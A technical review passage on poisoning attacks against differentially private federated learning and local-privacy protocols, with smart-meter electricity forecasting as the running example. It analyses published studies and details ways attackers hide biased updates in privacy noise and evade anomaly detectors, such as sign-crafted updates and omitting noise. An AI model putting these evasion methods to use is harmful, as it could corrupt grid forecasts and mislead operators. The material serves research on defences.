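A test shows only how a defence performs against the attacks someone has tried. The definition of differential privacy limits every attack, including those nobody has invented yet. Let D₀ be the data of the honest clients, and add the malicious clients one at a time to get D₁, D₂ and so on up to D_k. Each dataset differs from the one before by a single client, so the definition applies at every step. With δ = 0,

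Pr[M(D_k) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D_{k−1}) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S]

If δ is above zero, each step adds a δ that every later step multiplies by e^ε, so the right-hand side grows by δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

S can be any outcome the attacker might want. Suppose honest training has a 1% chance of producing a load-forecasting model that runs 5% too low at the evening peak. With ε = 0.5 and a negligible δ, two malicious clients can raise that chance to at most 2.7%, and five to at most about 12%. For ten clients the formula gives 148%, so it sets no limit.

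The bound weakens as the number of attackers grows, regardless of their share of the federation. In a national meter fleet, even 0.1% of clients is a large number, but a large fleet can also use a smaller ε. If the server keeps the noise in the average at the same size, doubling the number of clients lets it roughly halve ε, and the same bound then covers about twice as many attackers.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, expressed the bound as a limit on what an attacker can achieve. They gave the attacker a cost that measures how far the trained model is from the one it wants, and wrote J for the average cost over the randomness of training. If the cost is never negative, its average is the sum, over all cost levels, of the probability of exceeding that level. The group bound limits each of those probabilities, so it also limits the average:

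J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(clean)

The attacker must therefore change at least ln(τ)/ε records to cut its cost by a factor of τ. A tenfold cut requires at least 24 records at ε = 0.1 and at least 3 at ε = 1. The result is weaker when δ is non-zero, because changing enough records might then bring the cost to zero, which is impossible when δ = 0.

Ma and colleagues then attacked private models directly, using centralised training and simple regression models. Their most effective attack selected the records with the most influence on the result and adjusted them step by step, taking the privacy noise into account. In one test, the attacker could alter up to 100 of the 310 orthopaedic patient records used to train a model at ε = 0.1, and wanted the model to classify ten patients with abnormal spines as normal. The attack lowered the average loss on the attacker's chosen labels below that of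 an undecided model. In another test, on 1,598 wines at ε = 1, altering 100 records (about 6%) made the model rate a poor wine substantially higher.

The theoretical bound barely limits attacks of this size. With 100 altered records and ε = 0.1, it allows the attacker to reduce the cost function it is minimizing by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The actual attacks fell well short of their theoretical limits, although they came closer as ε grew. Ma and colleagues could not tell whether their attacks were too weak or the bound was too pessimistic because it ignores how the particular model learns.

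### Certifying a single prediction

*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) used the group bound to certify individual predictions of a federated model. A certificate is a proof that no attack by up to a certain number of clients can change the prediction.

Let p_A be the model's confidence in its top class for some input, averaged over the randomness of training, and let p_B be its average confidence in the runner-up. With δ = 0, k attackers can push p_A down to e^(−kε)·p_A at worst and p_B up to e^(kε)·p_B at most. The top class stays ahead as long as e^(−kε)·p_A is greater than e^(kε)·p_B. Taking logarithms gives

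k < ln(p_A / p_B) / (2ε)

With p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the right-hand side is ln 9, or about 2.2, so the prediction is safe against two malicious clients. The number falls quickly as ε grows:

| ε | Clients certified at 0.9 against 0.1 | Clients certified at 0.99 against 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

A realistic δ changes the result only slightly. The full formula adds δ/(e^ε − 1) to both p_A and p_B. With δ = 0.0029, the value Xie and colleagues used for 200 clients, the 2.20 in the example becomes 2.16.

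At ε = 3, the certificate covers even one malicious client only if the model is more than 400 times as confident in its top class as in the runner-up. For most predictions, it therefore could not have guaranteed the drop from 88% to 6% that Naseri and colleagues measured at that ε.

The certificate's meaning depends on how the privacy accounting defines neighbouring datasets. If they differ by adding or removing one client, the certificate guarantees the same prediction as if the attackers had never joined. Turning an honest client malicious then counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, which halves the certified number of attackers. Xie and colleagues describe attackers who replace honest clients, but they set the noise for a sensitivity of one clipping bound, so it is safest to read their figures as counting attackers added to the honest clients.

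A smaller ε raises the certified number of attackers only while the model stays confident. It requires more noise, which brings p_A and p_B closer together and eventually lowers the certified number. Xie and colleagues found the ε that certified the most attackers on three two-class tasks. With 200 simulated clients classifying handwritten 0s and 1s, it was about 0.63, where the model was still 97% accurate and the certificate covered about four attackers, or 2% of the clients. The best ε was about 0.15 for telling photographs of aeroplanes from birds, and about 0.22 for classifying the sentiment of tweets from 805 accounts. The certified number also fell when the clients' data differed more from one another, so it may be lower for household electricity data, which vary between homes.

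They also ran real attacks on the same models. Multiplying the poisoned updates by 50 or 100 made little difference to the damage, as expected when the server clips updates. The bound on attack cost was close to what the attacks achieved when there were few attackers, but much looser when there were many.

Computing a certificate takes a lot of computation because p_A and p_B are averages over many training runs. Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models for each setting. Even with that many, allowing for sampling error at 99% confidence lowers p_A by about 0.05 and raises p_B by the same amount. In the example with ε = 0.5, this reduces the log ratio to ln(0.852/0.148), or about 1.75, so the certificate covers one client instead of two. Each run also uses the private data again, which adds to the privacy loss. Certifying four attackers on the photographs at only 80% confidence brought the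 total to ε = 10.15. A utility would normally train and deploy one model, but the certificate applies to the average over many.

Better accounting can raise the certified number without any change to the training. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) replaces the single pair (ε, δ) with the mechanism's whole privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. For a single release with Gaussian noise, the gain is easy to work out by hand. By Balle and Wang's calibration, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 require noise of about 3.73C. Adding k malicious clients moves the noisy sum by at most kC, so a top-class confidence of 0.9 can fall no lower than

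Φ(1.28 − k/3.73)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With two classes, this stays above one half for up to four attackers, while the simpler formula certifies only one. The paper's own experiments cover centralised training on digits and small photographs. Its certificates also allow the attacker to alter the input at prediction time, as someone with a backdoor trigger would.

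*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) present ways to certify training without relying on privacy noise. Both describe the protection from differential privacy as statistical and limited to certain settings.

### Who must apply the mechanism

The client-level guarantee requires the server to clip every update and add the noise itself. If it does, the guarantee holds even when attackers don't cooperate. Xie and colleagues assume such a server, which the clients must trust.

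Secure aggregation removes the need for that trust but makes clipping harder, because the server can access only the sum of the updates and cannot shorten individual ones. Each client would have to prove cryptographically that its update is short enough. In 2019, Sun and colleagues called doing this efficiently an open research problem.

The level of protection matters just as much. Under sample-level privacy, k counts poisoned records. Xie and colleagues extend their certificate to this case, but only for attackers who falsify their data and otherwise run the private training program correctly. On the digits with ε around 0.4, they estimate that client-level privacy certifies robustness against about five attackers holding a total of about 1,250 records, while sample-level privacy certifies robustness against about 12 poisoned records. The figure of five does not quite match their stated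 maximum of about four. A compromised household meter that generates one training example an hour could reach 12 poisoned records in half a day.

Under local privacy, the attacker controls its own clipping and noise. Naseri and colleagues found that backdoors became more successful when honest clients applied local privacy and attackers did not. A similar problem arises in the shuffle model, in which clients randomise their data and an intermediary mixes the messages before analysis. *Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP* (2026) reports that malicious users can damage both the privacy guarantee and the results in this model, and proposes a defence for a broad class of queries.

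*Towards the Robustness of Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Qi, Wang and Huang, AAAI 2024) examines whether private federated learning is inherently robust. The experiments simulated 100 clients that were supposed to clip their updates and add noise before sending them, and 15% of the clients were malicious. The test data were handwritten characters from MNIST and FEMNIST and photographs from CIFAR-10. The table gives the attack success rate.

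| Training and attack | MNIST | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy, standard backdoor | 99.8% | 100% | 96.4% |
| Local noise, standard backdoor | 14.5% | 3.1% | 16.8% |
| Local noise, attackers add none | 17.1% | 2.4% | 53.6% |
| Local noise, attackers add none and match the length of noisy updates | 99.8% | 98.2% | 100% |

The noise did not solve the problem, although the second row alone would suggest it did. Leaving out the attackers' noise barely helped them on the handwritten characters, because the other 85% of clients still added theirs and the total noise fell by only about 8%. Qi and colleagues call this attack ineffective, which is hard to reconcile with its 54% success rate on CIFAR-10. The last attack worked almost every time, because the noise made honest updates about 100 times longer and the attackers could lengthen their poisoned updates by the same factor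 without standing out. The server could not clip all updates back to C without also removing most of what the honest clients had sent.

Qi and colleagues propose a filter called Robust-DPFL. The server averages all the entries of each update and uses the absolute value as the update's score. Independent noise largely cancels in the average, but a poisoned update that is 100 times too long still has an average about 100 times too large. The server sorts the scores into two groups and discards the updates in the higher one. Against the strongest attack, this cut the success rate to 0.4% on MNIST, 2.5% on FEMNIST and 1.6% on CIFAR-10, and accuracy stayed within about three points of that achieved with a perfect filter.

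An attacker who knows the rule can evade the filter by subtracting the update's average from every entry. This brings the score to zero but changes the update in only one of its millions of directions, so most of the backdoor should survive. The filter also always forms two groups, so it discards honest clients in rounds without attackers.

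## How privacy noise hides poisoned updates

The filter that Qi and colleagues propose is an anomaly detector, which the server uses to try to reject malicious updates before combining the rest. Central differential privacy does not interfere with it, because the server can examine the updates before adding any noise. Under local differential privacy, the server receives only noisy updates and must use them to identify dishonest clients.

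### The detection window

*Adversarial Classification Under Differential Privacy* (Giraldo, Cardenas and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with the example of a road sensor that counts cars. Suppose two successive readings normally never differ by more than c. The operator can raise an alarm at any larger jump, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden can increase the reading by at most c at a time. Privacy noise makes some honest readings jump further, so the operator has to widen the threshold to, say, 1.1c, which 99% of honest jumps stay within. The attacker can now make larger jumps, and can even set off the alarm occasionally without revealing the attack, because about 1% of honest readings do the same. *Security vs. privacy* (Giraldo, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu, 2017) had already pointed out that privacy noise can mask falsified data in this way.

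The definition of differential privacy limits how well any detector can do. Under the strict local definition, an honest dataset and a false one count as neighbours, so

Pr[alarm | false data] ≤ e^ε · Pr[alarm | honest data] + δ

With ε = 1 and a false alarm rate of 1%, no test can catch more than about 2.7% of the clients that train on false data but otherwise clip and add noise as instructed. If ε covers the whole training run, this limit applies to everything a client sends during the run, whatever analysis the server uses. A server that could exceed the limit could also tell one household's data from another's. Sample-level privacy restricts detection much less, because the limit rises with the number of falsified records and soon exceeds 100%, and an attacker usually falsifies many.

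An attacker that follows the protocol must keep its update within the clipping bound C before adding noise. If it ignores the protocol, it can send a larger bias disguised as noise, but the definition of differential privacy no longer guarantees that the bias will stay hidden.

### The largest shift that noise can hide

Giraldo and colleagues worked out how large such a bias can be. They measure how much the attacker's values stand out by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If honest values have probability density f₀ and the attacker's have density f_a, it is

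D(f_a ‖ f₀) = ∫ f_a(x) · ln( f_a(x) / f₀(x) ) dx

For each value the attacker might send, the logarithm measures how much more likely that value is under the attack than under honest noise. The integral averages this over the attacker's distribution. The divergence D is zero if the two distributions are identical. With n independent observations, a test that catches a fixed share of attacks can reduce its false alarm rate to roughly e^(−nD), so when D is small, the operator needs many observations to keep false alarms rare.

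The attacker wants the highest possible average while keeping the divergence at or below a limit γ. The best strategy is to multiply the honest density by e^(x/κ) and rescale it so that the probabilities add up to one, with κ chosen to make the divergence exactly γ. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, this moves the bell curve sideways without changing its shape. A shift of μ gives a divergence of μ²/(2σ²), and setting that equal to γ gives

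μ = √(2γ) · σ

With γ = 0.01 the attacker can shift the average by 0.14σ, and with γ = 0.5 by a full σ. Checking the variance does not reveal the shift, because the spread is unchanged. Laplace noise, which has longer tails, allows about the same shift when γ is small but a larger one when γ is large. At γ = 2, the shift is roughly 2.7σ, compared with 2σ for Gaussian noise.

Since σ is proportional to 1/ε in the classical formula, halving ε doubles the shift. *DeSMP* (Hossain, Islam et al., 2021) and *Adversarial Analysis of the Differentially-Private Federated Learning in Cyber-Physical Critical Infrastructures* (Hossain, Badsha et al., 2022) built attacks on federated learning from this result.

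### A detector designed for the shift

The operator has one advantage, which is that the privacy mechanism specifies the distribution of the honest noise exactly. Giraldo and colleagues therefore propose a likelihood-ratio test. It gives each value x the score

Λ(x) = ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

and raises an alarm when the score is too high. Here f₁ is the operator's guess at the attacker's distribution. They treat the choice of f₁ as a game in which the operator moves first and the attacker, who knows the detector, responds. The operator's best guess turns out to be the worst-case attack itself, and neither side can then gain by changing its strategy.

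The Gaussian case shows why. For a shift of μ, the score is linear in x, so its average depends only on the average of the attacker's values. An attacker who wants to keep the average score at or below γ cannot exceed a shift of √(2γ)σ, whatever the shape of its distribution. An attacker with less information cannot achieve a larger shift. This holds only if the operator knows which way the attacker wants to push.

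The detector adds up the scores of successive readings, raising the alarm if the total crosses an upper limit and clearing the sensor if it crosses a lower one. To keep the total between these limits for T readings on average, the attacker has to reduce γ in proportion to 1/T. If the operator accepts 1% false alarms and 1% missed attacks, γ is about 4.5/T. The attacker can then shift each reading by 0.30σ to last 100 readings, but by only 0.095σ to last 1,000.

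Giraldo and colleagues tested the attack on data from 27 road sensors along a Californian motorway. The attacker controlled 15 of them for two hours and tried to fake a traffic jam. Without privacy noise, the best hidden attack raised the estimated density by 2.37 vehicles per mile per lane. With noise for ε = 0.4 and an ordinary detector that checks each reading separately, it raised the estimate by 38.3, or 16 times as much. Congestion in their road model starts at 30. With the new detector, the attacker could still fake slight congestion, but not a jam. The room for hidden attacks at ε = 0.4 should be wider than in this test, because the noise had a standard deviation of 1,406, while the formula the paper quotes gives about 2,240.

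They also simulated electricity pricing for 1,405 households, in which an operator keeps adjusting the price so that demand matches supply. The meters add small random amounts to their readings, which together form Laplace noise in the total. Without the noise, the strongest hidden attack had little effect. At ε = 0.1, an attacker could evade the ordinary detector and cause a substantial mismatch between supply and demand, which on a real grid can damage equipment and trip relays. The new detector reduced but did not eliminate the mismatch.

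### Ten thousand parameters

In these tests, the detector checks sensor readings one number at a time. An update contains thousands of numbers, so it matters a lot whether γ limits the divergence of each number or of the whole update.

Suppose the update has 10,000 parameters and γ is 0.01 for each. The attacker adds 0.14σ to every parameter, which the server could not notice in any one of them. The server can combine all 10,000, however, and the result depends on how it does so:

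- The squared length of honest noise varies by about σ²√(2 · 10,000), or 141σ², from one draw to the next. The bias adds 10,000 · (0.14σ)², or about 200σ². This is only 1.4 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.
- The mean of the 10,000 coordinates varies by σ/√10,000, or 0.01σ. The bias moves it by 0.14σ, which is about 14 standard deviations and practically impossible by chance.

Divergences of independent parameters add up, so a limit of 0.01 per parameter allows a divergence of 100 for the whole update. An attack that is almost undetectable in each parameter is therefore easy for a server to detect by computing the mean.

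If γ = 0.01 applies to the whole update instead, the bias can be only 0.14σ long in total, or 0.0014σ per parameter. In the earlier example with ε = 1, σ was 4.84C, so this bias is 0.68C long. The clipping bound already allows honest clients to send longer updates than that, so an attacker this cautious gains nothing by breaking the rules. A claim that a bias of √(2γ)σ is undetectable is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether γ applies to each parameter or to the whole update.

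The test on the mean is easy to evade, though. An attacker can raise half of the parameters and lower the other half, which leaves the mean at zero and the squared length unchanged. A server that knew the pattern of signs could still detect the bias at 14 standard deviations, but there are 2^10,000 possible patterns. Even without deliberate evasion, a useful poisoned update is unlikely to push every parameter in the same direction.

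A bolder attacker could draw ordinary noise and keep the size of every entry, but choose the signs so that each entry pushes the model in the direction the attacker wants. If about half the signs are positive, the length, mean and histogram of the entries all look like those of an honest update. Yet the update reaches about 0.8σ√10,000 = 80σ, or 386C, in the attacker's direction, while an honest client may contribute at most C. Checks like these on a single update therefore offer little protection against an attacker who knows about them.

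Two attackers who use the same pattern are much easier to find. The cosine of the angle between two honest noisy updates is typically within about 0.01 of zero, because independent random vectors in 10,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular. The cosine between the two attackers' updates, whose signs match, is about 0.64. A single attacker who sends the same pattern in two rounds is just as easy to find if the server keeps the first update for comparison.

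### A bias that builds up

Privacy noise partly cancels from round to round, while a steady bias adds up. After T rounds, a bias of μ per round in one parameter totals Tμ, but noise with a standard deviation of σ per round accumulates to a standard deviation of only σ√T. With μ = 0.14σ, the bias equals 1.4 standard deviations of the accumulated noise after 100 rounds and about 4.4 after 1,000.

The noise hides the attacker from the server in any one round, but it does not protect the model over the whole training run. With 100 clients, one of them malicious, the bias of 0.14σ per parameter moves the average update in the attacker's direction by about 1.4 standard deviations of the noise in the first round. After 100 rounds, the model has moved by 14 standard deviations.

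A server that adds up each client's past updates can catch this attack quickly. Whatever the pattern of signs, the squared length of the sum exceeds the value expected from an honest client by about 1.4 standard deviations after one round and 14 after ten. The attacker could avoid this by changing direction every round, but then the bias would no longer build up in the model. The defence works only if the server can examine individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents, and if the same clients keep returning, as utilities and meters that take part in every round do, but phones that join once do not.

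Smaller violations are much harder to detect. Suppose an attacker sends a bias of 2C, twice the allowed limit. With σ = 4.84C in every round, the squared length of the sum reaches three standard deviations only after about 2,500 rounds. By then the client's total privacy loss is far above ε = 1. If the operator instead increases the noise in each round to keep the total at ε = 1, the squared length never reaches that threshold, because longer training requires noisier updates.

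### Why the server cannot enforce clipping

Under local privacy, the server has to trust each client to clip its own update. In the running example, an honest update is almost entirely noise. Its length is about 484C and varies by only about 3C, so the server can reject anything longer than, for example, 495C. But it cannot determine how much of an accepted update's length is noise.

As in the strongest attack that Qi and colleagues tested, a malicious client can leave out the noise and send a poisoned update of size 495C. This moves the average of 100 clients by almost 5C, while the other 99 clients together contribute at most about C. The honest clients' noise is too small to offset the shift, because its standard deviation along the attacker's direction is only about 0.48C. With the sign trick, the attacker still moves the average by 3.9C, and the entries of its update look like ordinary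 noise.

Clipping the noisy updates back to C or reducing the server's learning rate doesn't help, because either step shrinks the honest signal as much as the poison.

*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) proved that part of this problem is unavoidable. The proof starts from randomised response, the simplest form of local privacy. Suppose 100,000 meters report whether the household used more than a set amount of electricity, and each sends the true answer with probability 55% and the opposite otherwise. This gives ε of about 0.2. If every household had used more than the set amount, about 55% of the reports would be yes, and if none had, about 45% would be. To estimate the true share of households, the server has to stretch this ten-point range to cover 0 to 100%, which multiplies every change in the share of yes reports by ten.

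Suppose 1,000 of the meters, or 1%, send yes when they would otherwise have sent no. The share of yes reports rises by one percentage point, and the server's estimate rises by ten. If those households had lied about their consumption but randomised the answer properly, they could have moved the estimate by only one point. The ordinary noise in the estimate is about 1.6 points.

Cheu and colleagues show that the same holds for every protocol in which each user sends a single message. If m of n users are malicious, they can cause an error of about m/(εn), compared with m/n if they could only lie about their data. The server cannot remove this error with better statistics, because the manipulated messages look like honest messages from a population with different data. An estimate of an average gradient becomes worthless once the malicious share reaches roughly ε, and each round of federated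 training computes such an average.

Some protocols allow far more error from manipulation than this minimum. Cheu and colleagues compare two protocols for estimating how common each of d items is, which are equally accurate when all users are honest. In the first, public randomness fixes most of the message and the user contributes one bit, and the error from manipulation is about m√d/(εn). In the second, users choose the randomness themselves, and the error rises to md/(εn).

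One protocol for gradients assigns each client a random direction and collects a single randomised bit indicating whether the client's gradient points along that direction or against it. An attacker can choose the bit but not the direction. In 10,000 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one the attacker wants, with only about 1/100 of its length along it. This keeps the manipulation within a logarithmic factor of the unavoidable m/(εn). If clients instead add Gaussian noise to every parameter, the attacker can choose any direction, and its influence is about √d times larger, where d is the number of dimensions.

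Where manipulation is a concern, Cheu and colleagues recommend checking that clients randomise their messages, for example through software attestation, in which a device proves which program it is running. They also recommend cryptographic methods that imitate central privacy without a trusted server.

### Poisoning private statistics

In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, Cao, Jia and Gong (2019) studied attackers who want to make particular items look more common, rather than distort the whole estimate. In their setting, a company finds which items, such as browser homepages or emojis, are most common among its users. A utility could use the same methods to count appliance types or tariff choices.

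In OUE, a standard protocol, each user starts with a row containing a zero for every item and changes the zero for their own item to a one. The user's device then randomises the row: the one stays a one with probability 1/2, and each zero becomes a one with probability 1/(e^ε + 1), which is about 27% at ε = 1. A fake user can skip the randomising and put a one in the place of every item it wants to promote. To look normal, it adds ones in random other places until its row has as many as an honest user's row has on average.

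If a share β of all users is fake, and they promote r items whose true combined frequency is f, the estimated frequency of those items rises in total by

β(2r − f) + 2βr / (e^ε − 1)

The last term grows quickly as ε falls. The fake rows do not depend on ε, but the honest rows become noisier, so the server has to magnify small differences between them. Fake users who claim to have the item and then randomise properly gain only β(1 − f) at any ε. The table gives the results of both formulas for an item that 1% of honest users have, when 5% of all users are fake.

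| ε | Estimate if fake users only lie | Estimate if they craft the row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 13% |
| 1 | 6% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 6% | 106% |

An estimate above 100% would alert the server, so at very small ε the attacker has to weaken the attack or use fewer fake users. Cao and colleagues also attacked a protocol that lists only the most common items. With 5% fake users, they got ten randomly chosen items into the top 15 on all three datasets.

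With ten promoted items and no defence, the crafted rows raised the items' combined estimate by 1.58, or 158 percentage points. Forcing the estimates to be non-negative and add up to one reduced this to 0.46. Searching for suspicious patterns reduced it almost to zero, because the fake rows all had ones in the same ten places. In a protocol called OLH, where each user picks a hash function and reports one randomised hash value, the attack still raised the estimate by 0.43 with both defences in place. Fake users can pick different hash functions, so their reports probably share fewer visible patterns.

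Fake accounts for web services cost between a fraction of a cent and 50 cents at the time. A fake smart meter is harder to obtain because the utility installs the device and knows the address, so an attacker on the grid would more likely take over real meters. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (2025) considers similar attacks on rankings and assumes that attackers can estimate how common each item is from published statistics or a few compromised users.

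### A study that found little hindrance

Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Differential Privacy Hinder Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning?* and concluded that the noise does not significantly hinder detection. Ten simulated clients, up to three of them malicious, trained a model together, and every client was supposed to add Gaussian noise locally. The team used three datasets. Two contain network traffic with and without cyberattacks and have a million training samples each. The third, MNIST, has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits.

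The attackers either flipped the labels in their training data or reversed the signs of their model's parameters and scaled them up. The table gives the accuracy of the shared model.

| Dataset | No noise | Noise | Noise, flipped labels | Noise, reversed signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (network traffic) | 98.6% | 91.4% | 88.3% | 63.2% |
| CIC-IoT-2023 (traffic of connected devices) | 85.9% | 72.6% | 68.9% | 38.7% |
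| MNIST (digits) | 92.1% | 91.8% | 85.5% | 69.8% |

On both traffic datasets, the noise reduced accuracy more than the flipped labels did. An operator who watched only for a drop in accuracy could easily mistake the attack's effect for that of the privacy mechanism.

Their main detector avoids this by testing each new shared model on a confidential dataset at the server. It raises an alarm if the model's error rate exceeds a threshold set during honest training with privacy noise. In 100 simulated training runs per dataset, it correctly distinguished runs with flipped labels from honest ones 98.5% of the time on the first traffic dataset, 87.5% on the second and 96.5% on the digit dataset. For reversed signs, the figures were 98.5%, 90.5% and 98.5%. About one alarm in six was false on the second traffic dataset.

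This detector measures the poison's effect on the model using the average of all the updates, where some of the noise has cancelled out, so the detection window for a single noisy update matters less. But the detector cannot find a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy intact unless the confidential data contains the trigger. The server also needs representative test data, which a utility may not have if the data is too private to collect.

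The noise weakened the signal. When Aggarwal and colleagues added more noise by lowering ε from 10 to 0.1, the gap in error rates between poisoned and honest training shrank by 33% on the first traffic dataset and 41% on the second.

A separate algorithm is meant to identify the malicious clients. It measures how far each client's update lies from the average, sorts these distances into two groups and rejects the smaller group. At ε = 0.1, the gap between malicious and honest clients shrank by 48% and 81% on the two traffic datasets. The algorithm still separated the three attackers in the examples with strong noise, but the 100 runs that measured its accuracy used as little noise as possible. It also barely worked when only 5% of a malicious client's data was false.

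A larger model makes the attacker easier to find only if the poison grows with it, and harder to find if the poison stays the same length. Poison of length L increases a client's distance by roughly L²/(2σ√M), where M is the number of parameters, as long as the poison is much shorter than the noise. The length of the noise varies by about 0.7σ from one draw to the next, however large the model is. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that noise matters less in larger models because they divide each distance by M, which reduces the noise's contribution to about σ/√M. But dividing every client's distance by the same number does not change which clients stand out.

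They also trained four networks on MNIST, with between 13,600 and 1.38 million parameters, after changing the labels of some 1s to 7s. The larger networks stayed more accurate. All four seem to have used the same noise per parameter, computed for ε = 0.1. But their method clips each parameter separately, so the maximum length of an update grows with √M, where M is the number of parameters, and the noise must grow at the same rate to keep privacy equal. The largest network would therefore have needed about ten times as much noise per parameter as the smallest, and the lack of this extra noise may explain much of its advantage.

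The attacks in these tests were also fairly easy to find. The malicious clients did not cooperate or shape their updates to fit the noise, and all clients drew their data at random from the same pool. In a real federation of households, honest updates would differ much more, so the detector would need a wider threshold even without added noise.

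## Attacks tested on household electricity data

Giraldo and colleagues designed their shifted noise for sensor readings. Three papers led by Md Tamjid Hossain, published between 2021 and 2025, apply the idea to federated models of household electricity use. The attacks made the shared model less accurate, and the later attack evaded three anomaly detectors more often than random updates usually did. The evidence that privacy noise made this evasion possible is much weaker, because Hossain and colleagues tested the detectors at only one noise level. All their electricity data also came from a single house.

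### Shifting the server's noise

The first attack, *DeSMP* (2021), targets central differential privacy. Hossain and colleagues simulated 100 clients, 30 of which took part in each round. The server used the median length of the updates as the clipping bound. To make the model worse overall, the attacker replaced the server's noise with noise that had the same standard deviation σ but a mean of √(2γ)σ in every parameter, where γ limits how far the false noise may diverge from honest noise.

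This attacker is either on the communication link or at the server, and knows the parameters of the shared model and every client's model, as well as the noise mechanism and ε. Neither position fits the idea of hiding in the noise very well. Under central privacy, clients send their updates without noise, so an attacker who alters them on the way to the server has no noise to hide in. An attacker who controls the server's noise can hide changes in it, but could also change the model directly. It would be hiding from the clients or an outside auditor, since it already controls the server, where an anomaly detector would normally run.

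Increasing γ from 0.01 to 0.10 raised the test loss from 0.01 to 0.07 at ε = 8, and from 0.01 to more than 0.20 at ε = 4. Hossain and colleagues tried values of ε from 0.1 to 20 and concluded that stronger privacy gives the attacker more opportunity to poison the model. The model became unusable when ε was very small and γ was large.

Much of this follows from the formula for the shift. Multiplying γ by ten makes the shift about 3.2 times as large, and halving ε doubles it. If the loss is a squared error, as in the later papers, and the forecast error grows in proportion to the shift, the loss caused by the attack should rise tenfold with the change in γ and fourfold with the change in ε. The measured increases at ε = 8 and γ = 0.10 were sevenfold and roughly threefold, which is close enough given that the measured loss also includes errors an honest model would make.

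The experiment shows that a larger shift does more damage, but not that the shift would go unnoticed. Hossain and colleagues inferred stealth from the small loss of accuracy at low γ and did not run an anomaly detector. With 10,000 parameters, γ = 0.10 would move the mean of the noise by about 45 standard deviations. A client could probably detect this by comparing two successive versions of the shared model, since honest training rarely pushes every parameter in the same direction.

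The damage might also be obvious in the forecasts. The loss figures have no stated units, but if the readings were scaled to run from 0 to 1, a squared error of 0.20 would correspond to a typical error of about 45% of the range. A utility that compared its forecasts with later readings would almost certainly notice an error that large. A loss of 0.01 would correspond to about 10% of the range, which the utility might mistake for an ordinary bad forecast.

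### An attack from the meters

The 2022 preprint moves the attack to local differential privacy, where hiding it in the noise makes more sense. The attacker either controls a few meters or intercepts their updates on the way to an honest server. Hossain and colleagues assume that the attacker knows these meters' model parameters, the noise mechanism and the published ε, but little about the other meters. Their attack, α-MPELM, uses losses from earlier rounds to decide how strongly to poison the next one.

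Hossain, Badsha and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Gaussian Noise Variance for Dynamic Differential Poisoning in Federated Learning*, defend the assumption that the attacker knows ε by noting that large organisations publish their values, including Apple (2 to 16), Google (2.64) and the US Census Bureau (19.61). The assumption seems reasonable, because a privacy guarantee should not depend on keeping its settings secret and customers need to know ε to judge their protection.

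The 2025 paper is the journal version of the 2022 preprint. It has the same attack, dataset, main settings and headline results, so the three papers contain two sets of experiments, both from one group. The simulations had 100, 1,000 or 10,000 clients, of which 30, 300 or 3,000 took part in each round. ε was 0.5, 0.7 or 1, and δ was 0.001. That δ is large for the biggest simulation, because a mechanism could fully expose about ten of the 10,000 clients on average and still meet the privacy guarantee.

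In tests without a detector, stronger privacy raised the validation loss even when every client was honest, and a single malicious client raised it further. The effect was small at γ = 2 and clearer at γ = 3.

These γ settings of 1, 2 and 3 are large, shifting every parameter by 1.4σ, 2σ and 2.4σ. If noise makes up almost all of an honest update, the malicious updates are about 1.7, 2.2 and 2.6 times as long as honest ones. In the earlier example with 10,000 parameters, the length of honest updates varied by less than 1%, so the server could detect such an attacker from update length alone. α-MPELM usually lowers γ after a few rounds, sometimes to zero, so its later updates may be much harder to detect.

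### Compared with random updates

Hossain and colleagues tested α-MPELM against three detectors that Zhou and colleagues had proposed. The norm detector measures how far each update lies from the average of the others. The accuracy detector compares each update with that average on a validation dataset. The mixed detector rejects any update that either of the other two detectors flags.

For comparison, they also simulated malicious clients that sent random parameters limited by the clipping bound. The headline reductions in detection accuracy, of 6.8, 12.6 and 13.8 percentage points, compare α-MPELM with this random attack, not with normal operation or a system without privacy noise. The table shows the settings that produced those figures and one where the difference was much smaller. Its last column gives the accuracy of a detector that never raises an alarm, assuming that accuracy means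 the share of clients classified correctly.

| Detector | Malicious clients | Accuracy against random attack | Accuracy against α-MPELM | No alarms at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm, strict threshold | 10% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 90% |
| Norm, strict threshold | 30% | 92.2% | 85.4% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 10% | 86.8% | 74.2% | 90% |
| Mixed | 10% | 94.6% | 80.8% | 90% |

In another setting, with a looser threshold and 30% malicious clients, the norm detector did better against α-MPELM than against random updates because α-MPELM started with too much noise. α-MPELM still left the model with a higher loss than the random attack did.

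In the first row, the norm detector is about as accurate as one that does nothing (last column), so a difference of 1.2 points means little. The second row is better evidence that the attack evades detection, but the detector misclassified only 14.6% of all clients. Since attackers made up 30%, it must have caught at least half of them.

The accuracy detector misclassified 25.8% of clients against α-MPELM, when only 10% were malicious. Missed attackers can account for at most 10 percentage points of that error, so the detector must have rejected at least one in six honest clients. Rejecting honest clients can also damage a model, but it is a different problem from accepting malicious ones.

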